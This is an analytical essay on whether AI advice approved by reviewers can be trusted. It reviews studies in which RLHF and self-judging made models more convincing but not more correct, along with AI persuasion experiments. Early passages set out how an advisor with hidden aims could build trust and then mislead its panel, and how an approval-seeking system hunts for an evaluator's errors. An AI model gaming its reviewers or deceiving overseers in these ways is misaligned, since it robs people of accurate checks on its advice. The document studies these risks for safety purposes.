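Under the formula that Robinson and colleagues used, an advisor could get harmful advice followed by first giving advice that the model rates well, although they did not test this case. The estimate of the advisor's reliability starts at 0.5 and moves up or down with each rating. When the advice differs from the model's own choice, the model follows it if the estimate is higher than the model's usual success rate, which might be 0.7. After ten pieces of advice rated 0.54, the estimate is about 0.92. If the next piece is rated −0.47, the estimate falls only to 0.90, so the model follows the advice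 even though it rates the action as harmful. It would follow five such pieces in a row and ignore the sixth.

A more careful statistical treatment would not solve the problem. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 60% chance that its advisor is competent and shares its aims, a 10% chance that it is competent but has a different aim on one rare kind of question, and a 30% chance that it shares the ministry's aims but gets one answer in ten wrong. The two competent kinds always answer routine questions soundly. The ministry asks 50 routine questions, and all the answers are sound.

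| | Before | After 50 sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and shares the ministry's aims | 60% | 85.5% |
| Competent, with a different aim on the rare question | 10% | 14.3% |
| Less competent | 30% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a sound answer to a routine question | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Chance of a sound answer to the rare question | 87% | 86% |

The good record nearly rules out the less competent advisor, but the ministry can't use it to tell the other two apart, because both would have produced the same record. The ministry has good reason to trust the advisor more on routine questions but slightly less on the rare one, because the less competent advisor, whose mistakes were honest, would usually have been right on that question.

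A longer record of the same kind of question does not help. If 500 randomly chosen answers are all sound, the ministry can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.6% of answers to questions of that kind are unsound. But the ministry cannot conclude anything from this sample about other kinds of question, such as whether to give the advisor permanent control of the hospitals.

An advisor with its own aims may be reliable only within limits, like the wind gauge that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Those limits depend on when it would benefit from misleading the panel. Suppose the panel has a 20% chance of catching misleading advice, and the advisor would lose future influence it values at 100 units if caught. Misleading the panel is then worthwhile only if the advisor gains more than 25 units when it isn't caught. Such an advisor would be honest whenever it could gain less than that, and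 its honest answers would also build the trust it needs to mislead the panel when it could gain more.

This argument assumes that the advisor can tell which questions matter. If it cannot distinguish the real decision about the hospitals from an earlier question that looked just like it, then its answer to the earlier question is evidence of how it will answer the real one. The advisor's record is also stronger evidence if it includes questions on which the advisor had a lot to gain by misleading the panel but did not do so.

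### Aiming for approval

In these examples, the advisor sought approval as a means to something else. Developers could also build an advisor whose final goal is a high rating from its reviewer. In a debate among AI safety researchers, one participant argued that nobody should try to build a system this way, even with a very good reviewer.

The participant compared two ways a mother might change a son who neglects his schoolwork. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. If he cares about her ratings, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and a clever enough child would find them. Similarly, an advisor that aims for the panel's highest rating is looking for the panel's mistakes, because the plans the panel overrates most are among those it rates highest.

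On this view, it is misleading to call the rating a slightly inaccurate version of the real goal. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones have slightly different goals, but both would use great power to make diamonds. A system that wants a high estimate of the number of diamonds might make none, since it can get that estimate by deceiving the estimator. The participant was about 95% confident that developers would not produce an evaluator that could withstand an equally intelligent system proposing the plans, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat more intelligent.

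The argument is about what the finished system aims for. It does not rule out using ratings in training, because a child whose mother praises him for working hard may come to care about the work itself. It also does not rule out comparing plans, since people often think of two or three and take the one that feels best without searching all possible plans for the one that would feel best.

A critic replied that considering only a few plans does not make a system safe, because those few plans are not a random sample. Something produced them, and the danger may lie there. The critic went through several ways in which the plans might be safe:

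- They might resemble plans that people have tried before. This would help for a while, but eventually people will want new plans.
- They might come from a safe set, in which case someone needs to say what the set is and why the system stays inside it.
- They might reflect good values in the system, but then its developers have to instil those values, and they could instil slightly wrong ones.
- The system might not search very hard for good plans, which probably means that it is not very capable.

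The critic argued more broadly that it is also hard to make a system want the right thing. A mother who tries to make her son value hard work might end up with a son who values difficult courses, enrols in harder and harder ones, and gets worse and worse grades. A developer who mistakenly rewards a system for producing pictures of diamonds might create one that wants pictures rather than diamonds, and it would pursue that goal as effectively as another system would pursue a high rating. The critic also argued that a reviewer doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the system cannot find the remaining errors.

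The original participant answered that small errors in a system's values do less harm than small errors in an evaluator. A system that cares about diamonds may misjudge a plan, but it has a reason to avoid such mistakes, since they would leave it with fewer diamonds. If it cared about the evaluator's rating instead, it would have a reason to seek out the evaluator's errors. The critic accepted that nearly correct values might be good enough but thought that getting them nearly correct was the hard part.

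Another participant pointed out that the two sides were partly answering different questions, namely how a system should choose its plans and how developers can make it choose them that way. On the first question, the case against an advisor that aims for approval is strong, because its design would set it against the panel. But this does not show that the alternative is easier to build or that a ministry could recognise it. An advisor with a hidden wish to control the hospitals also needs the panel's approval, so it has much the same reason to look for the panel's mistakes.

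The critic's point about small numbers of plans applies to the ministry. If the advisor privately considered a million plans and showed the panel the three most likely to win approval for its own aims, all three could be manipulative.

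## Do AI systems selected by approval become convincing without becoming correct?

They can. In several experiments, AI systems that researchers trained or selected for approval won more approval without getting more answers right. The clearest one used an AI model as the reviewer. The best-known experiment with human reviewers had serious flaws in its training set-up, and the researchers who corrected part of that set-up did not repeat the test with human reviewers. None of the experiments showed that a system was trying to mislead anyone.

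### How ratings become a training signal

If a developer trains the next version of the advisor on the panel's verdicts, those verdicts help shape its advice. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose between two, and a reward model learns to predict their judgments. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

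Most reward models learn from pairs of answers. If the reward model gives answers *A* and *B* the scores *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*), training treats the probability that a person prefers *A* as

1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*)))

and adjusts the scores to fit the recorded preferences. The record contains which answer the person chose but not why.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and whether it scores well in training. Training raises the score directly. The developer hopes that approval and correctness will rise with it, but approval might rise without correctness.

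An approval rate can rise because a larger share of the advice is sound or because a larger share of the unsound advice passes screening, so the rise alone does not show which has happened.

Suppose half of the advisor's plans are sound, and the panel approves 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Training then raises the approval rate from 55% to 70%. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Before training | If the advisor gets better | If the advisor gets more convincing |
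|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plans that are sound | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Pass rate of sound plans | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pass rate of unsound plans | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Approval rate | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of approved plans that are sound | 73% | 91% | 57% |

Selecting from a fixed stack of plans cannot produce the last column, because it doesn't change how often each kind of plan passes. Training can change that rate by changing what an unsound plan looks like, so it can produce the last column.

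The ratings may also be a poor guide. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of these trials, and some praised the rejected answer for its accuracy. This suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly. It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, since nobody swaps the answers in ordinary training.

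Wu then trained reward models on data with some of the preferences reversed. With 10% reversed, the share of pairs that a reward model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. With half reversed, the preferences carried no information, and using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random. But the scores of the chosen answers still rose as the pool grew, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have seen steady improvement. The scores also correlated more strongly with length (0.39 instead of 0.16). These results are evidence of error in the training signal, but Wu did not test whether a model trained on such a signal learns to persuade.

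### An experiment with human reviewers

Wen and colleagues tested this by training two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People judged the models' answers and programs from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues ran this task with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, reviewers usually ran two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the tests supplied with each problem.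 The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between reviewers.

Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the false-pass rate only for questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model got wrong cannot explain the increase.

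| | Rise in approval | False-pass rate, before and after | Mistaken verdicts of all kinds, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, reviewers of the trained model did worse than chance. If about half of that model's answers were right, as in the other reading experiment, the reviewers must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones. That would be a real case of the reversal in which passing is evidence against soundness. But these reviewers were already struggling before the training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than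 most people can read in three minutes.

The reviewers tried at least as hard with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on both versions' reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the task, made more mistakes with the trained model, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people.

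The reviewers' comments help explain how the answers misled them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model defended one answer throughout with statistics or selected quotations. The programming model learned to write tangled code that reviewers found hard to read, so they relied on running tests, which the code often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the reviewers' tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original's program failed the reviewers' first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

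Wen and colleagues did not set out to train their model to deceive. They also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model. Their model may have had no internal sign that its wrong programs were deceptive, or the method may have missed the signs, so the result is weak evidence either way about whether the model intended to deceive.

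### The flaws in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had planned to build on this experiment, reran its training for the reading task with the general reward model in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* As in the original, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models either almost always chose answer A or almost always chose B, whatever the question. The original experiment's model chose B in 88.5% of cases even before the training.

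Chandna and colleagues traced this to the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although the model could take in about 4,000. They had another language model, GPT-4o, compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. The model being trained usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to identify it, so making the argument sound better was almost the only way to raise the score.

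Chandna and colleagues then corrected this one experiment. They gave both models the whole story, which required a newer language model that can take in longer texts. They also had the language model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

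This is strong evidence that the failure to become more correct came largely from the missing text, but weaker evidence about whether the trained model became more convincing when wrong. Chandna and colleagues had no people judge the new answers, so nobody knows how often reviewers would have approved the 28% that were still wrong. They also counted training as having gone wrong only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. That definition excludes a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat, even though such a model would be getting more convincing without getting more correct.

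According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors defended the missing information as part of the design, because real reviewers often lack the time to check a long source. In a written reply, they added that they had not prompted or trained the model to deceive, and that many companies without the resources of the largest AI developers also cut long texts short. The critics answered that the paper had not mentioned these choices. They also pointed out that judges who could not see the whole text in the earlier work cited as a precedent had other help, including a tool that checked quotations.

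Both sides are partly right. The ministry's panel is much like the reward model that wasn't given the story, because it judges an argument without the facts needed to settle it. But the ministry's advisor is supposed to know those facts, unlike a model given only the first page. Neither the advisor nor the reward model had the relevant facts in the original experiment, and both had them in the corrected one. Neither experiment tested the ministry's situation, in which a knowledgeable advisor is trained by a reviewer who can't check its answers. That training would favour the answer that is easiest to defend, whether or not it is right.

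The programming result has held up better, but it has problems too. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that reviewers found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The result also rests on only ten reviewers, and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). It is still the best evidence from this dispute that training on approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

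Chandna and colleagues accept that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly rewards misleading people, and they say that this has already happened in commercial systems. They distinguish the user feedback in those cases from the ratings of paid annotators. The difference could matter for the ministry. An annotator can follow written standards and judge an answer they have no stake in, whereas a district official who rates the advisor's plans may be pleased to hear that the district's existing policy was right.

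### Training a model on its own verdicts

An experiment with an AI reviewer is cheaper than one with human reviewers, and researchers can choose questions whose answers are beyond dispute. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training made the model more likely to give answers it had accepted and less likely to give those it had rejected. Zhou also checked the answers against the known solutions but did not use the results in training.

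On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers that passed rose from 72% before training to 94% afterwards, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 65% to 91%. By these figures, the share of passing answers that were correct fell from about 28% to about 21%, so after training a passing answer was hardly more likely to be correct than answers overall.

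Zhou also trained the model with a reward for matching the known solution. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed. This control links the inflated verdicts to the use of the judge as a reward, since the training method alone did not produce them.

A model that judges its own work might only be learning its own quirks, so Zhou had other models judge the same answers. The table shows one of the three training runs.

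| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from another developer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B, from another developer | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

After training, judges that had not been used in it accepted the model's wrong answers more often. These answers were tidy, with mistakes in the arithmetic, and were shorter on average than the wrong answers before training. So the model had learned more than to pad its answers or include a phrase that made its own judge accept them. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers accepted by all three rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers.

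The low accuracy was partly due to Zhou's instructions, which discouraged the model from reasoning before it answered and kept it at about 20% on problems it could otherwise mostly solve. When the model could reason, it was right far more often, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy was about 9 to 12 percentage points instead of 74. On a set of factual questions where 89% of the model's answers were already truthful, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct.

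Zhou notes that this gap can be no larger than the share of answers that are wrong. This limit applies to any judge, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The experiment showed that training came close to the limit, producing a gap of 74 points out of a possible 79. A ministry whose advisor answers routine questions correctly 98% of the time has little to lose from the gap on those questions, but it has much more to lose on questions that are hard even for the advisor, which may be the ones it most wants help with.

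The effect appeared in only three of five runs with a larger model, Gemma-3-12B. In those three, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no statistically significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise. Zhou suggests that whether a model finds the judge's weak spots during training depends partly on chance.

Plain selection produced the same pattern. Another small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. It approved about 47% of programs picked at random and about 88% of those it ranked highest, but the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The most effective of several defences Zhou tested was to make the judge commit to its own answer first.

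A model selected the answers in all of these experiments, and whether people would accept the same ones is an open question. There is also no sign of intent. Training raised the probability of whatever answers had passed, including wrong ones that looked right. Those wrong answers were convincing in the same sense as the epidemic plan whose style came from well-received reports.

### When the judge shares the mistake

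An answer can win approval without persuading anyone if the reviewer already shares its error. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports a case of this with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in a standard configuration from a widely used software package. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of twelve rounds, for a total of 96. Each program's score gave equal weight to a few visible tests and the judge's opinion, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next eight.

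One task was to merge ranges of numbers that touch or overlap. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs, respectively, scored highly but failed hidden tests. The winning program merged the range from 1 to 2 with the range from 3 to 4, which do not touch. The judge quoted the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score.

When Gozel asked the judge to solve the task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its wrong solutions contained versions of the same misunderstanding. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the task all three times and, as the judge, accepted only 4 flawed programs out of 96.

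The experiment was small, with four tasks and one family of judges. Two of the tasks showed no effect because the programs were already correct at the start, and in another no flawed programs were left by the last round. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and declares this as a competing interest.

Even so, this experiment separates error from persuasion more clearly than the others. Selection produced programs that matched the judge's existing assumptions. An advisor with no skill at argument could likewise come to give the ministry's experts plans that match their beliefs. If they are sure the elderly should always get the vaccine first, repeated rounds of approval will produce plans that put the elderly first, even in an epidemic where vaccinating schoolchildren first would save more lives.

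### Unwanted traits that come with better answers

Selecting by approval can also reinforce something harmful even as the advice improves. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an example by training a language model to answer any request containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained the model on the rankings.

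The share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% before this training to almost 100% afterwards. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 answers, with no further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%. The better answers happened to contain the word, and the rankings recorded only which answers were better. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually chose the one without the word.

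Human reviewers made the same choices. In a survey that used the same procedure, they preferred an answer that mentioned AI over one that didn't in 36% of pairs, and did the reverse in 1.3%. The answers they preferred were better by the standard they had been asked to apply.

Choosing the best of several answers gave Hahm and colleagues similar increases in nine more serious traits, including promoting a brand, claiming that one sex is superior, and favouring the model's own continued operation. The size of the increase depended heavily on how strongly the trait was linked to quality. Choosing the best of 16 raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33% when those answers were only slightly better than the rest, but did not raise it when they were no better.

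Suppose the ministry's advisor tends to give itself control of hospital scheduling in its best plans, perhaps because this tendency and its planning skill came from the same part of its training. The panel compares plans in pairs and picks the better one. Even if every verdict were correct, the next version of the advisor would ask for control more often. Looking harder for unsound plans would not help, because the plans the panel approves are sounder than the ones it rejects. The panel would have to notice the requests for control and judge them separately from the soundness of the plans.

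Collecting fresh rankings as the model changes is only a partial remedy. Hahm and colleagues repeated the process five times. The trait spread much more slowly in the fifth round, because by then both answers in most new pairs had it, so the rankings no longer favoured it. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

Hahm and colleagues planted the link themselves, and the effect does not require the model to know that it is being trained, though the word "tampering" suggests deliberate interference. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training, but they cite earlier work in which reward models trained to favour true statements also showed a political leaning. At least some unplanned links of this general kind therefore exist.

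## How often do people approve AI advice that is persuasive but wrong?

People often approve AI advice that is persuasive but wrong, though usually less often than they approve sound advice. In the experiment that comes closest to measuring both approval rates, people took a chatbot's recommendation about 89% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. Most other studies measure only one of the two rates, or how far people's opinions moved. The approval rate for wrong advice is hard to interpret by itself, because reviewers who approve 65% of wrong advice might approve 95% of sound advice or only 50%.

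### A choice between two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants an income of 100 units in each of six periods and asked how much of it they wanted to invest in a fund that followed an invented share index. Participants then chose between two providers of the fund. One charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and took 3%. If someone invests *x* units per period, the final value is proportional to

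(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

whatever the index does. The first provider is therefore always better for people who invest 66 units or fewer, and the second is always better for people who invest more. The answer does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk, so the researchers could classify every recommendation as sound or unsound.

Before choosing, some participants consulted a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed it to promote a randomly chosen one of the two providers. When they asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time, so it could identify when it was promoting the worse one. Some participants knew it only as an AI advisor. Others learned that it came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. Other groups consulted either another participant, who earned a commission for steering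 them to one provider, or someone who reported working as a financial advisor.

| Source of advice | Chose the promoted fund when it was better | Chose the promoted fund when it was worse |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 65.6% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 64.8% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 51.2% |
| Financial advisor | 82.2% | 61.6% |
| No advice (chose that fund anyway) | 63.7% | 36.3% |

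These are not quite pass rates, because some people who chose the promoted fund would have chosen it without advice. The last row adjusts for this. Across the two chatbots, advice promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by about 25 percentage points, and advice promoting the worse fund raised the share choosing that one by about 29.

Knowing about the bank's interest made no measurable difference. The bank's chatbot was clearly more persuasive than lay people, whether promoting the better fund or the worse one. The financial advisors came closer to matching it. When they promoted the worse fund, the difference between them and the chatbots could be due to chance, but only 200 investors consulted an advisor.

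### What these rates do to a stream of advice

Suppose 10% of an advisor's recommendations are unsound, and people follow 88.6% of the sound ones and 65.2% of the unsound ones, the combined rates for the two chatbots. By the share rule, 7.6% of the recommendations they follow are then unsound. In the three-class example, which used invented pass rates, the ministry's panel cut the unsound share from 10% to 4.1%.

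People who had not heard the chatbot's arguments would have separated sound from unsound advice slightly better. If they had chosen a fund alone, and the ministry had counted only the recommendations that matched their choice, 6.0% of those recommendations would have been unsound. Hearing the arguments made people agree with the chatbot more often, but made their agreement a weaker sign that the advice was sound. The drawback of consulting only people who have not heard the arguments is that they disagree with over a third of the sound advice.

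Whether people should use their own judgement at all depends on how reliable the advisor is. The table applies the same rates to more and less reliable advisors.

| Share of recommendations that are sound | Right choices if people always obey | Right choices if they judge for themselves | Right choices without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 64% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% | 64% |
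| 100% | 100% | 89% | 64% |

People would do better without the chatbot if fewer than about 54% of its recommendations were sound, and would do better to follow all of them if more than about 75% were. When an advisor is right 90% of the time, people reject 3.5 unsound recommendations and about 10 sound ones in every 100. Screening at that rate is worthwhile only if following an unsound recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

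These figures assume that people would follow advice at the same rates however reliable the advisor was. In the experiment, about half of the recommendations were unsound, and each person made only one choice, so nobody could learn how reliable the chatbot was. Rejecting its advice also meant taking the other fund, whereas a district that rejects an epidemic plan can go back to its routine, which may be less harmful than taking the wrong alternative.

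### When the better choice looks worse

The averages hide a large difference between people who invested little and people who invested a lot. Without advice, most people in both groups chose the provider with the lower percentage fee, which was correct for the large investors but wrong for the small ones. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on a familiar rule, since investors often compare funds by annual percentage charge.

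| Source of advice | Small investors: followed when better | Small investors: followed when worse | Large investors: followed when better | Large investors: followed when worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 74.4% | 84.2% | 95.0% | 51.6% |
| Bank's chatbot | 85.6% | 81.1% | 93.3% | 52.1% |
| Lay person | 66.4% | 76.7% | 91.7% | 29.5% |
| No advice (chose that fund anyway) | 28.1% | 71.9% | 87.7% | 12.3% |

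Small investors followed advice from the neutral chatbot more often when it was wrong than when it was right, and the same was true of advice from lay people. In both cases, an investor's acceptance of the advice was evidence that it was wrong. This happened where the sound advice was surprising. The evidence is thin because each figure for small investors who received advice comes from roughly 130 people, and the pattern did not appear with the bank's chatbot.

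Small investors also gained most from sound advice. Only 28% of them chose the better fund on their own, compared with 74% or 86% when a chatbot promoted it. Their approval was therefore a poor sign that a recommendation was sound, even though sound recommendations helped them greatly. A ministry whose experts would think it absurd to vaccinate schoolchildren first is in a similar position. An advisor that explained that plan well might persuade them, but it might just as easily persuade them to accept a bad plan that suited their habits.

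The large investors were more financially literate on average, and 88% of them chose correctly without help. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 48% did. Either their knowledge gave them little protection, or many of them had been right only because the familiar rule happened to give the right answer in their case.

### Explanations for false claims

The fund experiment does not separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of naming a provider. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated similar effects in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false". Others also saw an explanation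 that GPT-3, an early language model, wrote by completing the words "This is true because" or "This is false because".

The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports the wrong label. GPT-3 had no incentive to deceive and completed whichever sentence they gave it. The averages below are participants' ratings after the feedback, derived from the study's regression results.

| Feedback | True headlines | False headlines |
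|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Correct label and explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| Wrong label | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 |

People still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones after seeing a wrong label alone, but they rated false headlines higher than true ones when the wrong label came with an explanation. Even then, the false headlines averaged 2.64, below the midpoint of the scale, so people still leaned towards disbelieving them. The ratings measure strength of belief, so they cannot be converted into pass rates.

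Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 to 0.40 points. This does not show that false arguments are more convincing, because people who had already rated a headline correctly had little reason to change their rating after honest feedback and plenty of room to change it after wrong feedback. The researchers had not included this comparison in the analysis plan they registered beforehand, and the paper's text and table differ on which statements the two numbers describe.

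In the same test with trivia statements, explanations made no significant difference, but labels alone had a very large effect. False statements averaged 3.48 after a wrong label and 2.29 after a correct one, while true statements averaged 2.43 after a wrong label and 3.81 after a correct one. People with little information to judge by may defer to the system, in which case wrong advice does not need to be persuasive.

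When a deceptive explanation for a false headline did not logically support its conclusion, its effect on belief was 0.35 points smaller. An epidemic panel that checks whether each step of an argument follows from the last could therefore catch some bad plans, but not a plan that follows logically from a false forecast. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected than others, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation.

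### Asking the advisor to justify itself

Participants in the fund experiment rarely questioned their advisor, and most often sent only one message. A panel of experts would presumably ask more. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of them attempts to check what the model had recommended.

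When the consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and comparisons to support its original answer. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them that it was making an effort, but kept the same conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. Sometimes it treated its errors as minor or blamed the consultants for not supplying data.

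A good advisor would do some of this, because it should defend a correct recommendation and supply more evidence when asked. But the consultants met the same kind of defence when the recommendation was wrong. A reviewer can't judge advice by how the advisor responds to objections if the advisor defends sound and unsound advice equally well, or if it gives way every time.

The researchers believe that this persuasion undermines human review, and one of them says users may give in because they are worn down. Walsh gives no figures for how often the consultants accepted wrong recommendations or rejected right ones. Testing whether questioning makes a check worse would require comparing the pass rates of sound and unsound advice with and without questioning. For example, questioning would be well worth doing if it raised the pass rate from 70% to 90% for sound advice and from 30% to 35% for unsound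 advice.

### Wrong answers that look like the textbook

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 students who had studied digital logic to compare how GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Claude Haiku answered ten questions about electronic circuits. None of the systems matched the official solution to any of the first seven questions. On those questions, the students judged wrong answers to be correct 68% of the time.

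For each question, students compared two systems and said whether the first, the second, both or neither had answered correctly. Where every answer was wrong, only "neither" was right, so a random choice would have been wrong 75% of the time. The students did little better, choosing wrongly 68% of the time. The share of wrong answers they approved was somewhere between 34% and 68%, because a student who chose one system approved one wrong answer but rejected the other. It would be 34% if every mistaken student chose a single system, and 68% if every one chose "both".

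The students also chose which systems to compare and knew their names, so reputation may have influenced their judgments. Another AI system graded the answers strictly by comparing each one with the official solution. In two of the seven questions, the systems designed circuits that worked but broke the question's wiring rules. Calling one of these circuits correct was a smaller mistake than accepting one that would not work.

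All three systems answered the last two questions correctly. Thota and colleagues write that students rated these answers highly, but the paper gives no approval rate to compare with the 68%. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the students distinguished right answers from wrong ones or approved nearly everything.

One question that GPT and Claude both got wrong showed a counter with unusual wiring, which steps through 0, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4 before repeating. Both described an ordinary counter that runs from 0 to 7. Their answers resembled what students had seen in textbooks, and checking them meant tracing the signals through the circuit step by step. Such an answer is plausible because it would usually be right, and the same is true of an epidemic plan that repeats a familiar policy in unfamiliar circumstances.

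### What makes a model persuasive

Larger experiments have measured persuasion without classifying the advice as sound or unsound. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Many of the issues have no agreed right answer, so the accuracy figures cover the supporting claims, not the positions the models argued for.

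The most effective strategy was to supply a lot of information. According to The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*, models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models given basic instructions. Each additional factual claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

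Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was prompted to pack in information, and 78% otherwise. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of about 9.4, and almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. The most persuasive set-up made about 22 claims per conversation, and all but six or seven were accurate. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones that help its case and start adding weaker or invented ones. Persuasion and error would then rise together because making more claims increases both. Either way, a panel impressed by the amount of supporting evidence would be relying on a feature associated with lower accuracy.

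*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more than professional canvassers, world-championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament did, even when the humans chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Experts who were then coached, including through practice against the AI system that had beaten them, could do no better than match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length. This suggests that the AI systems' advantage comes largely from delivering more information faster.

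An earlier comparison, *This House Debates AI*, found a much closer result. The language model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of its debates against 20 experienced human debaters and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. It was an older model, and the test also differed because raters picked a winner and did not report whether they had changed their own minds.

### Persuasion by good reasons

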